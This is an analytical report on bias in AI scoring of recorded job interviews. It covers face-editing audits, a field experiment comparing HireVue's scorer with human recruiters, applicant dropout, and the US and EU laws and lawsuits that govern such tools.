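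The researchers describe the higher ratios as substantial improvements in fairness. For gender, this is hard to accept, because selection was about as uneven after the edit as before, with the advantage reversed. Before the edit, the men's selection rate was 0.29 times the women's. Edited men were selected at 3.3 times the women's rate, so the women's rate was 0.30 times the men's. Mujtaba and Mahapatra reply that a ratio above 1 is not a problem in an audit, whose purpose is to see whether the scores change at all. That is reasonable, but it means the size of the ratio can't also measure an improvement in fairness.

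### What else changed in the picture

If the men had got fewer places only because they looked male, an accurate edit should have brought them roughly to the women's rate, or about 83 places, but they got 140. The men may have had other advantages that looking male had outweighed. The edit may also have made them look more stereotypically feminine than the real women, or changed something other than gender.

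Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, had set out this difficulty when they tested a smile detector with edited faces. They measured the average change in score,

sensitivity = average of [f(G(z + α)) − f(G(z))],

where G is the image generator and f is the model under test. A large value can mean that the model responds to the attribute. It can also mean that the edit changed something else, and that the model responds to that. When they added or removed make-up, for instance, the hair sometimes changed too, or a beard appeared or vanished.

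Some attributes are hard to change separately because they often appeared together in the generator's training pictures. In an older generator that Shen and colleagues examined, the directions for gender, age and glasses overlapped considerably, so making a face older also tended to make it more male, and adding glasses changed age and gender. An edit from man to woman could therefore also make the person look younger or remove their glasses. Bavarian journalists had already found that adding glasses changed Retorio's scores. StyleGAN separates attributes better, though Shen and colleagues found that its direction for age still tended to include glasses.

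The step that removes visual flaws is another possible cause. According to the paper, Mujtaba and Mahapatra applied it after each change of gender, race or age. The baseline frames were rebuilt without any such change, so the edited faces may have looked cleaner than the ones they were compared with. All three edits raised the interview score in the face-only model, as one would expect if a cleaner picture raises everyone's score.

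Making the opposite edits would help to separate these explanations. If looking like a woman raises a man's score, looking like a man should lower a woman's. If both edits raise scores, the cause is probably the editing. The researchers did edit some women to look like men to test the classifier, but they report scores only for edits of the lower-scoring groups.

### How well the edits worked

The classifier's results are somewhat reassuring about the gender and age edits. The table shows the share of each group's clips that the classifier assigned to the correct group before the edit and the share it still assigned to that group afterwards.

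| Group edited | Recognised before | Still recognised after |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 85% | 23% |
| Women | 93% | 61% |
| African-American | 92% | 68% |
| 40 or over | 85% | 17% |

The classifier no longer labelled most of the edited men as male, but it still labelled about two thirds of the edited African-American speakers as African-American. The race edit was therefore weak, and the small change in the full model's selections doesn't rule out a larger effect of race. Scaling up the face-only result wouldn't reliably correct for the failed edits, because some of the extra places may have gone to people whose apparent race hadn't changed.

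No people judged whether the edits looked right. Balakrishnan and colleagues used human observers for this, partly because a classifier can confuse the same attributes as the generator. Denton and colleagues also called for human checks. They chose not to edit gender, arguing that such an edit only changes features that a culture associates with men or women, and that publishing the results could reinforce the stereotype. An audit of a hiring tool still has a good reason to edit gender, since the law protects men and women from being treated differently on that basis. But the objection is relevant to what the edit represents, and it may help explain why the edited men overshot.

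The generator was also trained mostly on pictures of white faces. *PULSE* (2020), which used an earlier version to sharpen blurred photographs, warns that the resulting bias carries over into any later use. Rebuilding an African-American speaker's face could therefore make it look whiter even before the deliberate edit. This would shrink the racial gap in the baseline and make the edit's effect look smaller.

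### Small numbers and chosen cut-offs

One result changed a surprising amount when the researchers rebuilt the frames without changing anyone's group. When they selected everyone with an interview score above 0.75, the face-only model's impact ratio for African-American speakers was 0.61 with the original frames and 1.31 with the rebuilt ones. Using only the first ten frames of each clip, without rebuilding them, gave 0.99, so comparing only 0.61 with 1.31 could mislead a reader into thinking that the generator had removed the bias and then reversed it.

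The more likely explanation is that very few clips passed the cut-off. The published ratios for race and gender with rebuilt frames are both consistent with 44 clips passing, seven of them showing African-American speakers. If one of those seven had shown a white speaker instead, the ratio would have fallen from 1.31 to 1.09. The gap in average scores between white and African-American speakers was much more stable, at 0.46 standard deviations with the original frames and 0.42 with the rebuilt ones. Among the top 200, the ratio was 0.29 with both sets of frames.

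This instability also undermines the result after editing. At the 0.75 cut-off, the race ratio in the face-only model rose from 1.31 before editing to 3.19 after. But the ratio of 1.31 already favored African-American speakers, even though the model gave them lower scores on average.

Mujtaba and Mahapatra tried several cut-offs and kept the two that showed the most pronounced bias. Choosing about 3% of applicants is plausible for a popular job, but selecting cut-offs for the widest gap tends to favor those where chance has widened it. An auditor could avoid this by fixing the cut-off in advance or using the employer's own.

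The results for age are the least reliable. Since ChaLearn cut several clips from most of its videos, the 226 clips probably show only around 70 different people. In the face-only model, the age gap rose from 0.18 to 0.44 standard deviations when the frames were rebuilt, although nobody had been made to look older or younger. The selected groups contained between zero and nine clips of older people. These data can't show whether looking older lowers a person's chances of being selected.

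The evidence is stronger for gender than for race. The rise from 34 to 140 places is too large to be explained by a few clips, most of the men's apparent gender changed according to the classifier, and the full model's result moved in the same direction. Changes to the face alone can therefore alter this model's scores considerably. Apparent gender is likely one of the causes, but its share of the effect is unknown. For race, the gap before editing is well established and comes mainly from the picture. The rise from 8 to 27 places is consistent with the model responding to apparent race, but this is unproven because the edit was weak and the full model's result rose by only one place.

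### Better edits and other cues

Newer image editors can change a face more precisely. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) made 480 versions of 48 workplace photographs, changing the apparent race and gender but keeping the clothes, pose, lighting and background. Their checks found the intended race and gender in 97.9% of cases. They asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to compare versions of the same picture. The models tended to choose the man as the higher earner and the woman as safer to approach. A model can therefore favor a group on one question and disfavor it on another, so an audit needs to check each trait as well as the overall interview score.

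Other parts of a person's appearance, such as clothing, may influence a model's judgments more than gender, race or age. In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose between pairs of words, such as "conscientious" and "careless", for 500 computer-generated faces. Age and body type affected the answers roughly twice as much as ethnicity and gender did. When they changed one feature of each person at a time, clothing had the largest effect. Judgments of personality changed less than judgments of wealth or style. The models were given only still pictures and no interview answers, so the effects may differ in size in a real assessment. But a tool that marks down overweight applicants could pass an audit that covers only gender and race.

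### Testing a commercial system from outside

The method's main advantage is that an auditor only needs to submit videos and see the scores, so the vendor can keep its software, training data and labels secret. The auditor doesn't need to know anyone's true personality either, because the method compares scores for two versions of the same person. It can therefore detect bias that a model has learned from its labels.

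A careful audit would submit each video at least four times: the original twice, a rebuilt copy with no change of group, and the edited copy. The repeated original shows how much the scores vary by chance, and the rebuilt copy shows the effect of the image generator. A difference between the edited and rebuilt copies would be evidence that the apparent group affects the score only if it were larger than the chance variation.

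Mujtaba and Mahapatra tried the method only on their own model. The journalists who tested Retorio used a commercial product, but they didn't change the speaker's apparent gender or race. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a similar method for software that scores job applications, and lists tests of live commercial systems as future work.

Applicants often don't see their scores, so an outside auditor needs help from an employer or a way to pose as one. Vendors have also begun to look for altered recordings, and their software could flag an auditor's videos as fraud. HireVue now sells checks on candidates' identity, surroundings and sound, according to its page *The integrity layer that helps identify cheating in the hiring process*. Brighthire, a subsidiary of Zoom, looks for the visual traces that image generators leave in live interviews,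 as reported in Biometric Update's *Brighthire uses Zoom signals to detect deepfakes in job interviews*. An employer or regulator could avoid being flagged by arranging the test with the vendor, but the vendor would then know about the audit.

Editing the face also can't test a system that scores only the transcript, because the words stay the same. An auditor would have to change the voice before the speech-recognition software transcribes it, or rewrite the answers in another group's way of speaking without changing their substance. Mujtaba and Mahapatra leave both voice and text to future work. Rewriting is harder, because different wording can make an answer better or worse as well as change who the speaker sounds like.

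## 2024 to 2026: a commercial scorer compared with human recruiters

An employer that gives up automated scoring usually goes back to human recruiters, whose scores have gaps too, so whether a tool makes hiring fairer depends partly on the recruiters it replaces. HireVue's researchers couldn't compare the tool with recruiters because they had no human ratings of the people whose job outcomes they studied. Avery, Ip and colleagues made that comparison in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), with more than 1,000 people applying for real jobs.

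### The experiment

In spring 2024 the researchers advertised three technology jobs across the United States, for a programmer, a web designer and a content creator. They told the 3,296 applicants that they had passed the first stage and randomly assigned each a next step. For 2,535 people this was a recorded interview, in video or audio only. Another 94 had a live interview on Zoom, and 667 only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested.

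Avery's registration of the experiment, *The Supply Effects of Additional Screening in Recruitment* (2024), names HireVue as the interview platform. Applicants answered five questions, with a minute to practise each one and up to two minutes to record the answer. HireVue's tool then scored the transcripts from 0 to 5. It scores competencies rather than the Big Five traits: communication in every answer, plus one other competency per question, such as dependability, adaptability or composure (handling stress, which resembles emotional stability).

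The tool is the RoBERTa-based type described earlier. HireVue trained it on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts. The tool received only the transcript, without the applicant's résumé, gender or race.

Four professional recruiters scored the same interviews on the same scale as the tool, but they watched the video or listened to the audio. They didn't know about the tool or the experiment. Most interviews were scored by one recruiter, chosen at random. All four scored a random sample of 100 people, and their scores correlated at 0.66 with each other. The tool's scores correlated at 0.43 with the recruiters' scores, compared with an average of 0.66 with those of HireVue's own trained raters in the company's earlier study.

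### Gaps in opposite directions

The final sample had 1,019 people with recorded interviews. The researchers standardized each set of scores within each job, so the large share of women among applicants for the content job could not create a gender gap in scores. They grouped Asian applicants with white applicants, because Asian workers are not underrepresented in technology jobs, and compared this group with minority applicants, nearly all of whom were Black or Hispanic.

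| Measure | HireVue's tool | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in standard deviations, women minus men | 0.25 | −0.11 |
| Gap in standard deviations, minority minus white and Asian | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| Women's share of the top 25% | 51.9% | 37.1% |
| Minority share of the top 25% | 37.4% | 30.3% |
| Impact ratio by gender, top 25% | 0.65 (men lower) | 0.84 (women lower) |
| Impact ratio by minority status, top 25% | 0.80 (white and Asian lower) | 0.91 (minority lower) |

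The impact ratios are calculated from the published shares. Women made up 41% of the people interviewed and minority applicants 32%.

The share of women was 15 percentage points higher on the tool's shortlist than on the recruiters', and the share of minority applicants was 7 points higher. Avery and colleagues correctly present this as a gain in diversity. But the tool's gender gap, which favored women, was more than twice as large as the recruiters' modest gap in favor of men. The tool's shortlist also fails the four-fifths rule by gender, which the recruiters' shortlist passes.

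In the tool's top 10%, about 100 people, men were selected at half the rate of women. The paper also gives a top 10% for the recruiters, but they gave so many people the same high score that this group is identical to their top 25%. Women made up 58% of the tool's top 10% and 37% of the recruiters', but these figures compare a strict cut-off with a lenient one, so the top 25% is the better comparison.

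The disagreement between the tool and the recruiters is well established. In regressions comparing the two scores for the same person, recruiters rated men 0.34 standard deviations higher relative to women than the tool did, and minority applicants 0.33 lower relative to everyone else. The evidence that the recruiters themselves favoured men is weaker. The gap of 0.11 in their scores could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it comes from only four recruiters at one firm, so another four might have had a wider gap or none.

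The tool's gaps may not be the same at other employers either, because both are outside the range that HireVue's researchers had found at four employers (−0.20 to 0.10).

### Whose gap is closer to the truth?

Comparing the tool with recruiters shows how far apart they are, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong. Suppose the women in this sample were better than the men by T standard deviations in the competencies that both were supposed to measure. Then

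tool's error = 0.25 − T

recruiters' error = −0.11 − T.

If T is zero, the tool and the recruiters are both biased, the tool more so. If T is 0.25, the tool is accurate and the recruiters underrate women by 0.36. The tool is closer to the truth than the recruiters whenever T is above 0.07, the midpoint of their two gaps. For minority applicants, the midpoint is about 0.03.

There is some evidence that T was above zero. When Avery and colleagues adjusted for a standard set of background characteristics, the tool's gender gap halved, from 0.19 to 0.095 points on its five-point scale. About half of the gap was therefore associated with differences in the applicants' backgrounds, some of which may matter at work. The tool's gap between minority and other applicants fell only slightly after the adjustment, from 0.135 to 0.118 points.

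The experiment also can't show why the two sets of scores differ, because the recruiters had different information as well as different judgement. They could react to a voice, an accent or a face, while the tool had only words. Having recruiters score the transcripts alone would have separated the two explanations. In two earlier field experiments, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that human evaluators scored women lower than men, and that showing them the applicants' AI scores closed the gap. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) reports that hiding the names also closed it. This suggests that the evaluators were reacting to gender itself, at least in those experiments.

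Another possible cause is the penalty on score gaps that HireVue described in its earlier study. If the current scorer still uses that penalty, it may offset differences that the expert raters saw between groups. Among applicants for whom those differences are smaller or reversed, the same correction could put women ahead.

### Careers a year later

About a year after the applications, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn and found profiles for roughly 80% of them. The table shows how many percentage points more likely each outcome was when the score was one standard deviation higher. The last two columns come from a model that includes both scores.

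| Outcome | Tool alone | Recruiters alone | Tool, with recruiters' score | Recruiters, with tool's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Unemployed applicant found work | 7.9 | 1.2 | 8.8 | −2.0 |
| Senior job title | 6.1 | −1.2 | 7.7 | −4.0 |

The tool's score predicted all three outcomes. The recruiters' score alone predicted only the first, and it added almost nothing once the model included the tool's score. Avery and colleagues describe the tool as generally at least twice as predictive as the recruiters. For a new job or role, the ratio is slightly less than two when each score is used alone and much higher when they are used together.

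Both the tool's scores and the recruiters' scores were weak predictors. The published results correspond to correlations with getting a new job or role of about 0.14 for the tool and 0.08 for the recruiters. About 44% of the applicants had a new job or role after a year. If the scores follow normal curves, that share would be about 53% among the quarter of applicants the tool scored highest and 49% among the quarter the recruiters scored highest.

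The tool's lead is also less certain than it appears in the table. In the combined model, the difference between the two scores is significant only at the 10% level for the first two outcomes, which the researchers had registered in advance. The difference is much clearer for senior job titles, but they added that outcome later, and it is a poor test of prediction because a person's latest title may be one they already held when they applied. After adjustment for experience, education and similar characteristics, the tool's link with seniority was also significant only at the 10% level.

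Part of the recruiters' disadvantage comes from using one person per interview. If 0.66 is a fair estimate of a single recruiter's reliability, averaging the ratings of a very large panel would raise their correlation with finding a new job from 0.08 to about 0.10. This would narrow the difference but not close it.

A new job is also an imperfect sign of ability, because it depends on who was hiring, how hard the person looked, and whether other employers discriminate. Over 60% of the Fortune 100 used the interview platform at the time, so some applicants may have got their new jobs through the same scoring tool. That would make the tool look accurate even if it had only given the same people high scores twice. None of the outcomes measures job performance.

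The career data can't settle the question about T either. Each standard deviation in score went with a 7.2-percentage-point higher chance of finding a new job, so the tool's gender gap of 0.25 standard deviations implies that women should have found new jobs 1.8 points more often than men. With about 780 people, the standard error of that difference is 3.6 points, and a study would need about 25,000 people to have a good chance of detecting it. Avery and colleagues found that the scores predicted a new job about equally well for men and women, and for minority and other applicants. That is reassuring about accuracy within each group, but a tool can rank women correctly among themselves and still score all of them too high or too low.

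### Where the recruiters lost accuracy

The recruiters scored five answers in order. Their scores for later answers correlated above 0.80 with their score for the first, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the tool. The recruiters' later scores barely improved the prediction of who found a new job, while each of the tool's scores improved it somewhat. The researchers call this anchoring, meaning that a first impression pulls later judgements towards it. However, a recruiter who liked someone's voice or manner throughout would produce the same pattern.

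The recruiters' scores also drifted upwards over the day, even though they saw applicants in random order. Their later scores predicted careers less well. Nearly half of their scores were between 3 and 4. Recruiters who used more of the scale tended to predict better, but with only four recruiters this is very weak evidence.

These faults could explain why the recruiters predicted less accurately, but not why they ranked men higher. Fatigue affects a recruiter's ratings of men and women alike, and random errors shrink a standardized gap instead of creating one. Without such errors, the recruiters' gender gap would have been about 0.14 instead of 0.11.

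### Who never records an interview

The scores cover only people who completed an interview, and most of those invited to record one did not.

| Next step | All applicants who completed it | Top quarter by résumé score | Applicants with a postgraduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click a link | 85% | 89% | 88% |
| Live interview | 68% | 70% | 77% |
| Recorded interview | 40% | 40% | 41% |

Recorded interviews therefore drove away more than half of the applicants who would otherwise have continued. Strong applicants left about as often as weak ones, so the employer had a much smaller pool that was no better qualified on paper. The share who continued was 6 points lower for video than for audio. It was 3 points lower when applicants were told that AI, rather than the hiring team, would assess them, but that difference could be chance.

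Women completed recorded interviews 5.1 percentage points less often than men. Among people who only had to click a link, the gender difference was not significant. The recording itself seems to have discouraged women more than men, although the result of testing this directly is borderline (p = 0.055). The researchers found no similar pattern by race.

To find out why people drop out, Avery and colleagues showed 606 people with suitable skills one of the job ads and an imaginary interview invitation. Those invited to a recorded interview thought 35% of applicants had been invited, compared with 21% among those invited to a live one, so they expected more competition. They also rated the process as less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 against 7.8. Expected competition and perceived fairness, together with other beliefs such as those about pay and effort, accounted for most of the difference between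 the groups in stated willingness to take part. Competition and fairness mattered to both men and women, so they don't clearly explain why more women dropped out.

Dropout and scoring have to be combined to see who reaches the shortlist. Women completed recorded interviews at roughly 0.88 times men's rate. For an employer who shortlists the top 25%,

with recruiters: 0.88 × 0.84 = 0.74

with the tool: 0.88 × 1.54 = 1.36.

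So a woman invited to record an interview was about a quarter less likely than a man to reach the recruiters' shortlist, but about a third more likely to reach the tool's. (The 1.54 is the tool's ratio of 0.65 inverted to put women's rate first.) With a cut-off so lenient that the employer keeps nearly everyone who completes the interview, the scores would hardly matter, and the result would depend almost entirely on who drops out. This fits an earlier summary of the experiment, *The Unintended Effects of Recruitment Technology*, which looked at shortlists of more than half of the candidates and found that recorded interviews raised the share of men.

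Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI assessment itself deters women. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that it narrowed the gender gap in completed applications, apparently because women expected human evaluators to be biased. Irlenbusch and colleagues found the opposite in an online experiment with written applications. Applications fell by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men when ChatGPT alone evaluated them, compared with human evaluation. Women who disliked competition received the best scores from ChatGPT of any group, yet they applied least often.

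Applicants may mind AI less when it holds a conversation. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters scored every interview. People interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and those hired were no less productive. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). According to Chicago Booth, applicants reported gender discrimination about half as often after an AI interview. The study tested AI as an interviewer, not as a scorer, and covered one recruitment firm and one type of job.

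In a hiring experiment described in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), 75% of the people invited to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview for a junior engineering job didn't complete it. The dropout rate was about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points lower for men than for women. Some of the 75% would have lost interest anyway, and the experiment had no comparison group that was asked only to confirm interest, so it's unknown how many people dropped out because of the interview.

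### Older applicants

Avery and colleagues did not compare scores by age. Their interviewees averaged 6.3 years of experience, so the sample probably contained few workers near the end of their careers.

Aka and colleagues provide a little evidence on age from the interviewing system of micro1, a recruitment company that employs two of the four authors. They ranked the same applicants by AI interview score and by résumé score. The third of applicants who gained most from the AI ranking had an average age of 24.2, and the third who lost most averaged 27.0. One would expect this difference when a skills test replaces a score that rewards a long career, and little can be inferred from it about applicants in their fifties. Age did not predict who dropped out.

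An employer that checks only overall results could miss a gap by age. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, cites an audit by Galdón-Clavell of about 497,000 records from a partly automated public employment service. Groups did equally well overall, but the audit found disparities by age, by salary and among people who belonged to more than one group.

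## What the law requires when scores differ between groups

Under US federal law, an employer faces legal trouble when a score gap lowers one group's selection rate and the employer can't show that the score is sufficiently related to the job. No federal statute forbids the gap itself. The same test applies to a recruiter's judgement and to software. As of December 2026, the test is still in federal statute, but the federal agencies that used to enforce it have stopped.

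### Title VII, from 1964 to 1991

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers intentional discrimination, known as disparate treatment. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) it has also covered disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral rule excludes one group more than another without a good enough reason. Duke Power required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

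The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978 turned this into instructions for employers. Section 4 contains the four-fifths rule for identifying adverse impact. Under section 3, a procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. Section 14 describes three ways to do so. An employer can show that scores correlate with job performance, that the test is a sample of the work itself, or that it measures a characteristic that matters for the job. Section 14 rules out the second method for personality traits, so a vendor can't defend a conscientiousness score by pointing out that the interview question was about deadlines.

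In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII as section 703(k). A claim has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

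The same act added section 703(l), which bans employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out standardizing each applicant's features against those of applicants of the same gender, one of the methods Booth and colleagues tested.

HireVue's penalty on score gaps is a harder case. The developers use data on gender, race and age during training, but the finished model applies one formula to everyone. A vendor can argue that it alters nobody's score. An applicant who lost a place can answer that the developers chose that formula because of how it would change the results for each group. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) partly supports each side. The Supreme Court held that New Haven broke the law when it threw out a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. But the Court said that an employer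 may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity.

### One failing ratio, step by step

Suppose an employer had shortlisted the top quarter of applicants by their HireVue scores in the hiring experiment by Avery and colleagues. About 132 of 418 women (31.6%) and 123 of 601 men (20.5%) would have made the shortlist, an impact ratio of 0.65. If a rejected man sued, Title VII would protect him as it would a woman.

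The first step is fairly easy for him once he has the employer's records. The ratio is well below four fifths, and random selection would produce a difference this large less than once in 10,000 tries. He doesn't have to explain how the model works, because section 703(k) lets a court treat a process as one practice if nobody can separate its parts. The employer also can't defend itself by showing that it later hired equal numbers of men and women, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse an earlier discriminatory stage.

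At the second step, the employer would point to HireVue's validation study, in which scores correlated at 0.24 with job outcomes. But that evidence came mostly from call centres, and the jobs here were in technology. Under the guidelines, an employer can borrow another organisation's study only if the jobs involve substantially the same major work behaviours. Under Section 9, an employer also can't rely on the reputation of a test or its publisher in place of evidence. The employer could also cite the applicants' careers a year later, though getting a new job elsewhere is weak evidence of how well someone would do this one.

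A Big Five score would be harder for the employer to defend. By the rough estimate given earlier, a video-based conscientiousness score would have a correlation of 0.09 with job performance and explain less than 1% of the differences in performance between employees. In a study of 300 employees, that correlation would not be statistically significant. If the employer shortlists the top quarter, a randomly chosen person from the shortlist would outperform a randomly chosen reject about 54% of the time, compared with 62% for a correlation of 0.24 and 50% for a lottery. Many of the rejected men would have done the job just as well. Under section 14 of the guidelines, a low correlation from a large study gets close review if the adverse impact is large.

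If the employer meets its burden at the second step, the man must propose an alternative. Human recruiters are the obvious one, since their shortlist had a ratio of 0.84, but their scores predicted careers less well and their time costs more. He might do better proposing the same tool trained with a different penalty. The vendor could test whether that version is equally accurate, but an applicant would need a court order or the vendor's help to find out.

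### Age

Age claims fall under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, not Title VII. The act protects people aged 40 and over, and the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under it in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005). Employers have an easier defence than under Title VII because they only have to show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have held, in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2016) and *Kleber v. CareFusion Corp.* (2019), that the act's disparate-impact provision protects employees but not outside applicants. In the states those courts cover, an older applicant rejected after a video interview would need to prove intentional discrimination or rely on state law.

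The 1991 ban on adjusting scores doesn't mention age. In *General Dynamics Land Systems v. Cline* (2004), the Supreme Court also held that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act allows employers to favour older workers over younger ones. Federal law therefore gives developers more freedom to correct an age gap than a gap by gender or race.

### Rules written for hiring software

People use general discrimination law after they have been turned down for a job and suspect discrimination. The newer laws mostly require notice, testing or record-keeping beforehand.

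| Rule | Dates | Does it require anyone to measure gaps? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | In force since January 2020, reporting duty since January 2022 | By race and ethnicity, if software alone decides who gets an in-person interview |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforcement since July 2023 | Yes, by sex and by race or ethnicity |
| EU AI Act, ban on inferring emotions at work | Applies since February 2025 | No |
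| California regulations on automated-decision systems | In force since October 2025 | No, but testing counts as evidence |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, AI amendment | In force since January 2026 | No |
| Colorado AI act | Moved from February to June 2026, with a replacement planned for January 2027 | Yearly review for discrimination |
| EU AI Act, duties for hiring systems | Originally August 2026, with December 2027 as the planned new date | Developers must check their data for bias |

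The Illinois video act is the only one in the table aimed at recorded interviews. Before the interview, the employer has to tell applicants that AI may analyse the video, explain how it works and what kinds of characteristics it assesses, and get their consent. Applicants can have the video deleted within 30 days of asking. The act's reporting duty covers only employers that rely solely on the software to choose whom to meet, so an employer can easily avoid it by having a recruiter look at the scores and make the final choice.

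New York City's law requires employers to have a tool independently audited for bias no more than a year before they use it, and to publish a summary of the audit. For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median of the whole sample, then divides each group's share by the highest share. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although that ratio would be evidence for anyone who wanted to sue under Title VII.

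The audit's median cut-off is lenient. HireVue's researchers reported a gap of 0.14 standard deviations, which fails the four-fifths rule if an employer takes the top 10% but would give a ratio of about 0.89 in the audit. The audit also leaves out age. The city's rules cover a tool only if its score is the sole factor, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a person's decision, so an employer that calls the score one consideration among several may conclude that it needs no audit.

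California's Civil Rights Council amended the regulations under the state's employment discrimination law to cover automated-decision systems. One example in the regulations is the analysis of facial expression, word choice or voice in online interviews. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. In a lawsuit, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that tested once at the median score and ignored a gap would get little help from that test. The state law also protects people aged 40 and over from age discrimination.

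Illinois's second law makes it a civil rights violation to use AI that discriminates in hiring, even unintentionally. The statute covers AI that "has the effect of" discriminating. It doesn't use the term "disparate impact", but the state's Human Rights Commission enforces it as a disparate impact law, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. Employers must also tell applicants that they use AI.

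Colorado's 2024 act set the most extensive requirements. It required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". It also required employers to assess high-risk systems every year, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce it. Legislators postponed the act in 2025 and then turned to a narrower replacement based on notice, explanation and human review. If the replacement keeps its planned start date, neither version binds employers in December 2026.

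In his December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, President Trump singled out the Colorado act, arguing that it might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal outcomes. That could happen if a score gap reflects a real difference in the trait, but not if it comes from raters' prejudice.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply the ban to job applicants too. They limit it to inferences from biometric data, such as the face or voice, so software that analyzes only a transcript falls outside it.

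It is less clear whether the ban covers personality scores. The act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring "emotions or intentions", and its recitals give examples such as happiness, anger and embarrassment. Conscientiousness and, despite its name, emotional stability are lasting tendencies, not emotions or intentions. Under the recitals, detecting a smile doesn't count as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. On this reading, the ban would allow a model that predicts extraversion directly from facial movements, but the "positive emotion" score that Singhania and colleagues computed from faces would be banned in hiring.

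The counter-argument is that many systems infer personality from emotion, for instance by treating frequent signs of happiness as evidence of extraversion. Such a system infers emotions even if its final output is a personality score. The ban's purpose also supports this reading, since the recitals cite the weak scientific basis of emotion recognition, differences in expression between cultures, and the power employers have over staff. Whether the ban covers a system may therefore depend on how the vendor built the model, which an applicant can't see. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

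A lawful personality scoring system would still be high-risk, because the act classifies software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk. Developers will have to manage risks, examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document the system and allow for human oversight. They may process data on ethnicity where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Employers will have to tell applicants that they use the system, and rejected applicants can ask for an explanation of its role. The act sets no limit on the size of score gaps.

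These duties were to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and both the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed 2 December 2027 as the new date. Older EU directives already ban indirect discrimination by sex, ethnic origin, age and disability. As in US law, the employer has to justify a practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage.

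### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other lawyers filed a complaint with the EEOC and the Colorado Civil Rights Division for an Intuit employee they call D.K. She is Indigenous and deaf, and had applied for promotion to seasonal manager. According to the complaint, Intuit required an interview on HireVue's platform and refused her request for captions made by a person. She was then turned down and advised to practise "active listening".

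Her lawyers argue that speech-recognition software works worse for deaf speakers and for people who speak English with a Native American dialect or accent. They bring claims under Title VII, Colorado law and the Americans with Disabilities Act, which requires reasonable accommodation and restricts tests that screen out people with disabilities. Intuit says the complaint has no merit and the company accommodates all applicants. HireVue also rejects the complaint and says Intuit did not use an AI assessment for this job.

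Much of the case therefore depends on whether software scored the interview. If HireVue is right, the evidence on biased scoring has no bearing on D.K.'s rejection, but her claim about the captions would remain. The disability claim also doesn't require a measured gap between groups, because being refused a reasonable accommodation is enough. This helps applicants whose group is too small for the four-fifths rule to be useful.

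### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over hiring software is about screening written applications, not video interviews. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

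Workday argued that it isn't an employer and that its customers make the hiring decisions. In 2024 the federal court in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent, because the employers had handed it part of the work of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 the court let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so they could join the age claim.

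The latest dispute was over disability discrimination and California law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday said that the state's civil rights laws didn't apply. The judge called this argument "odd" and said it would instead expose the California company to the laws of every other state and country (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

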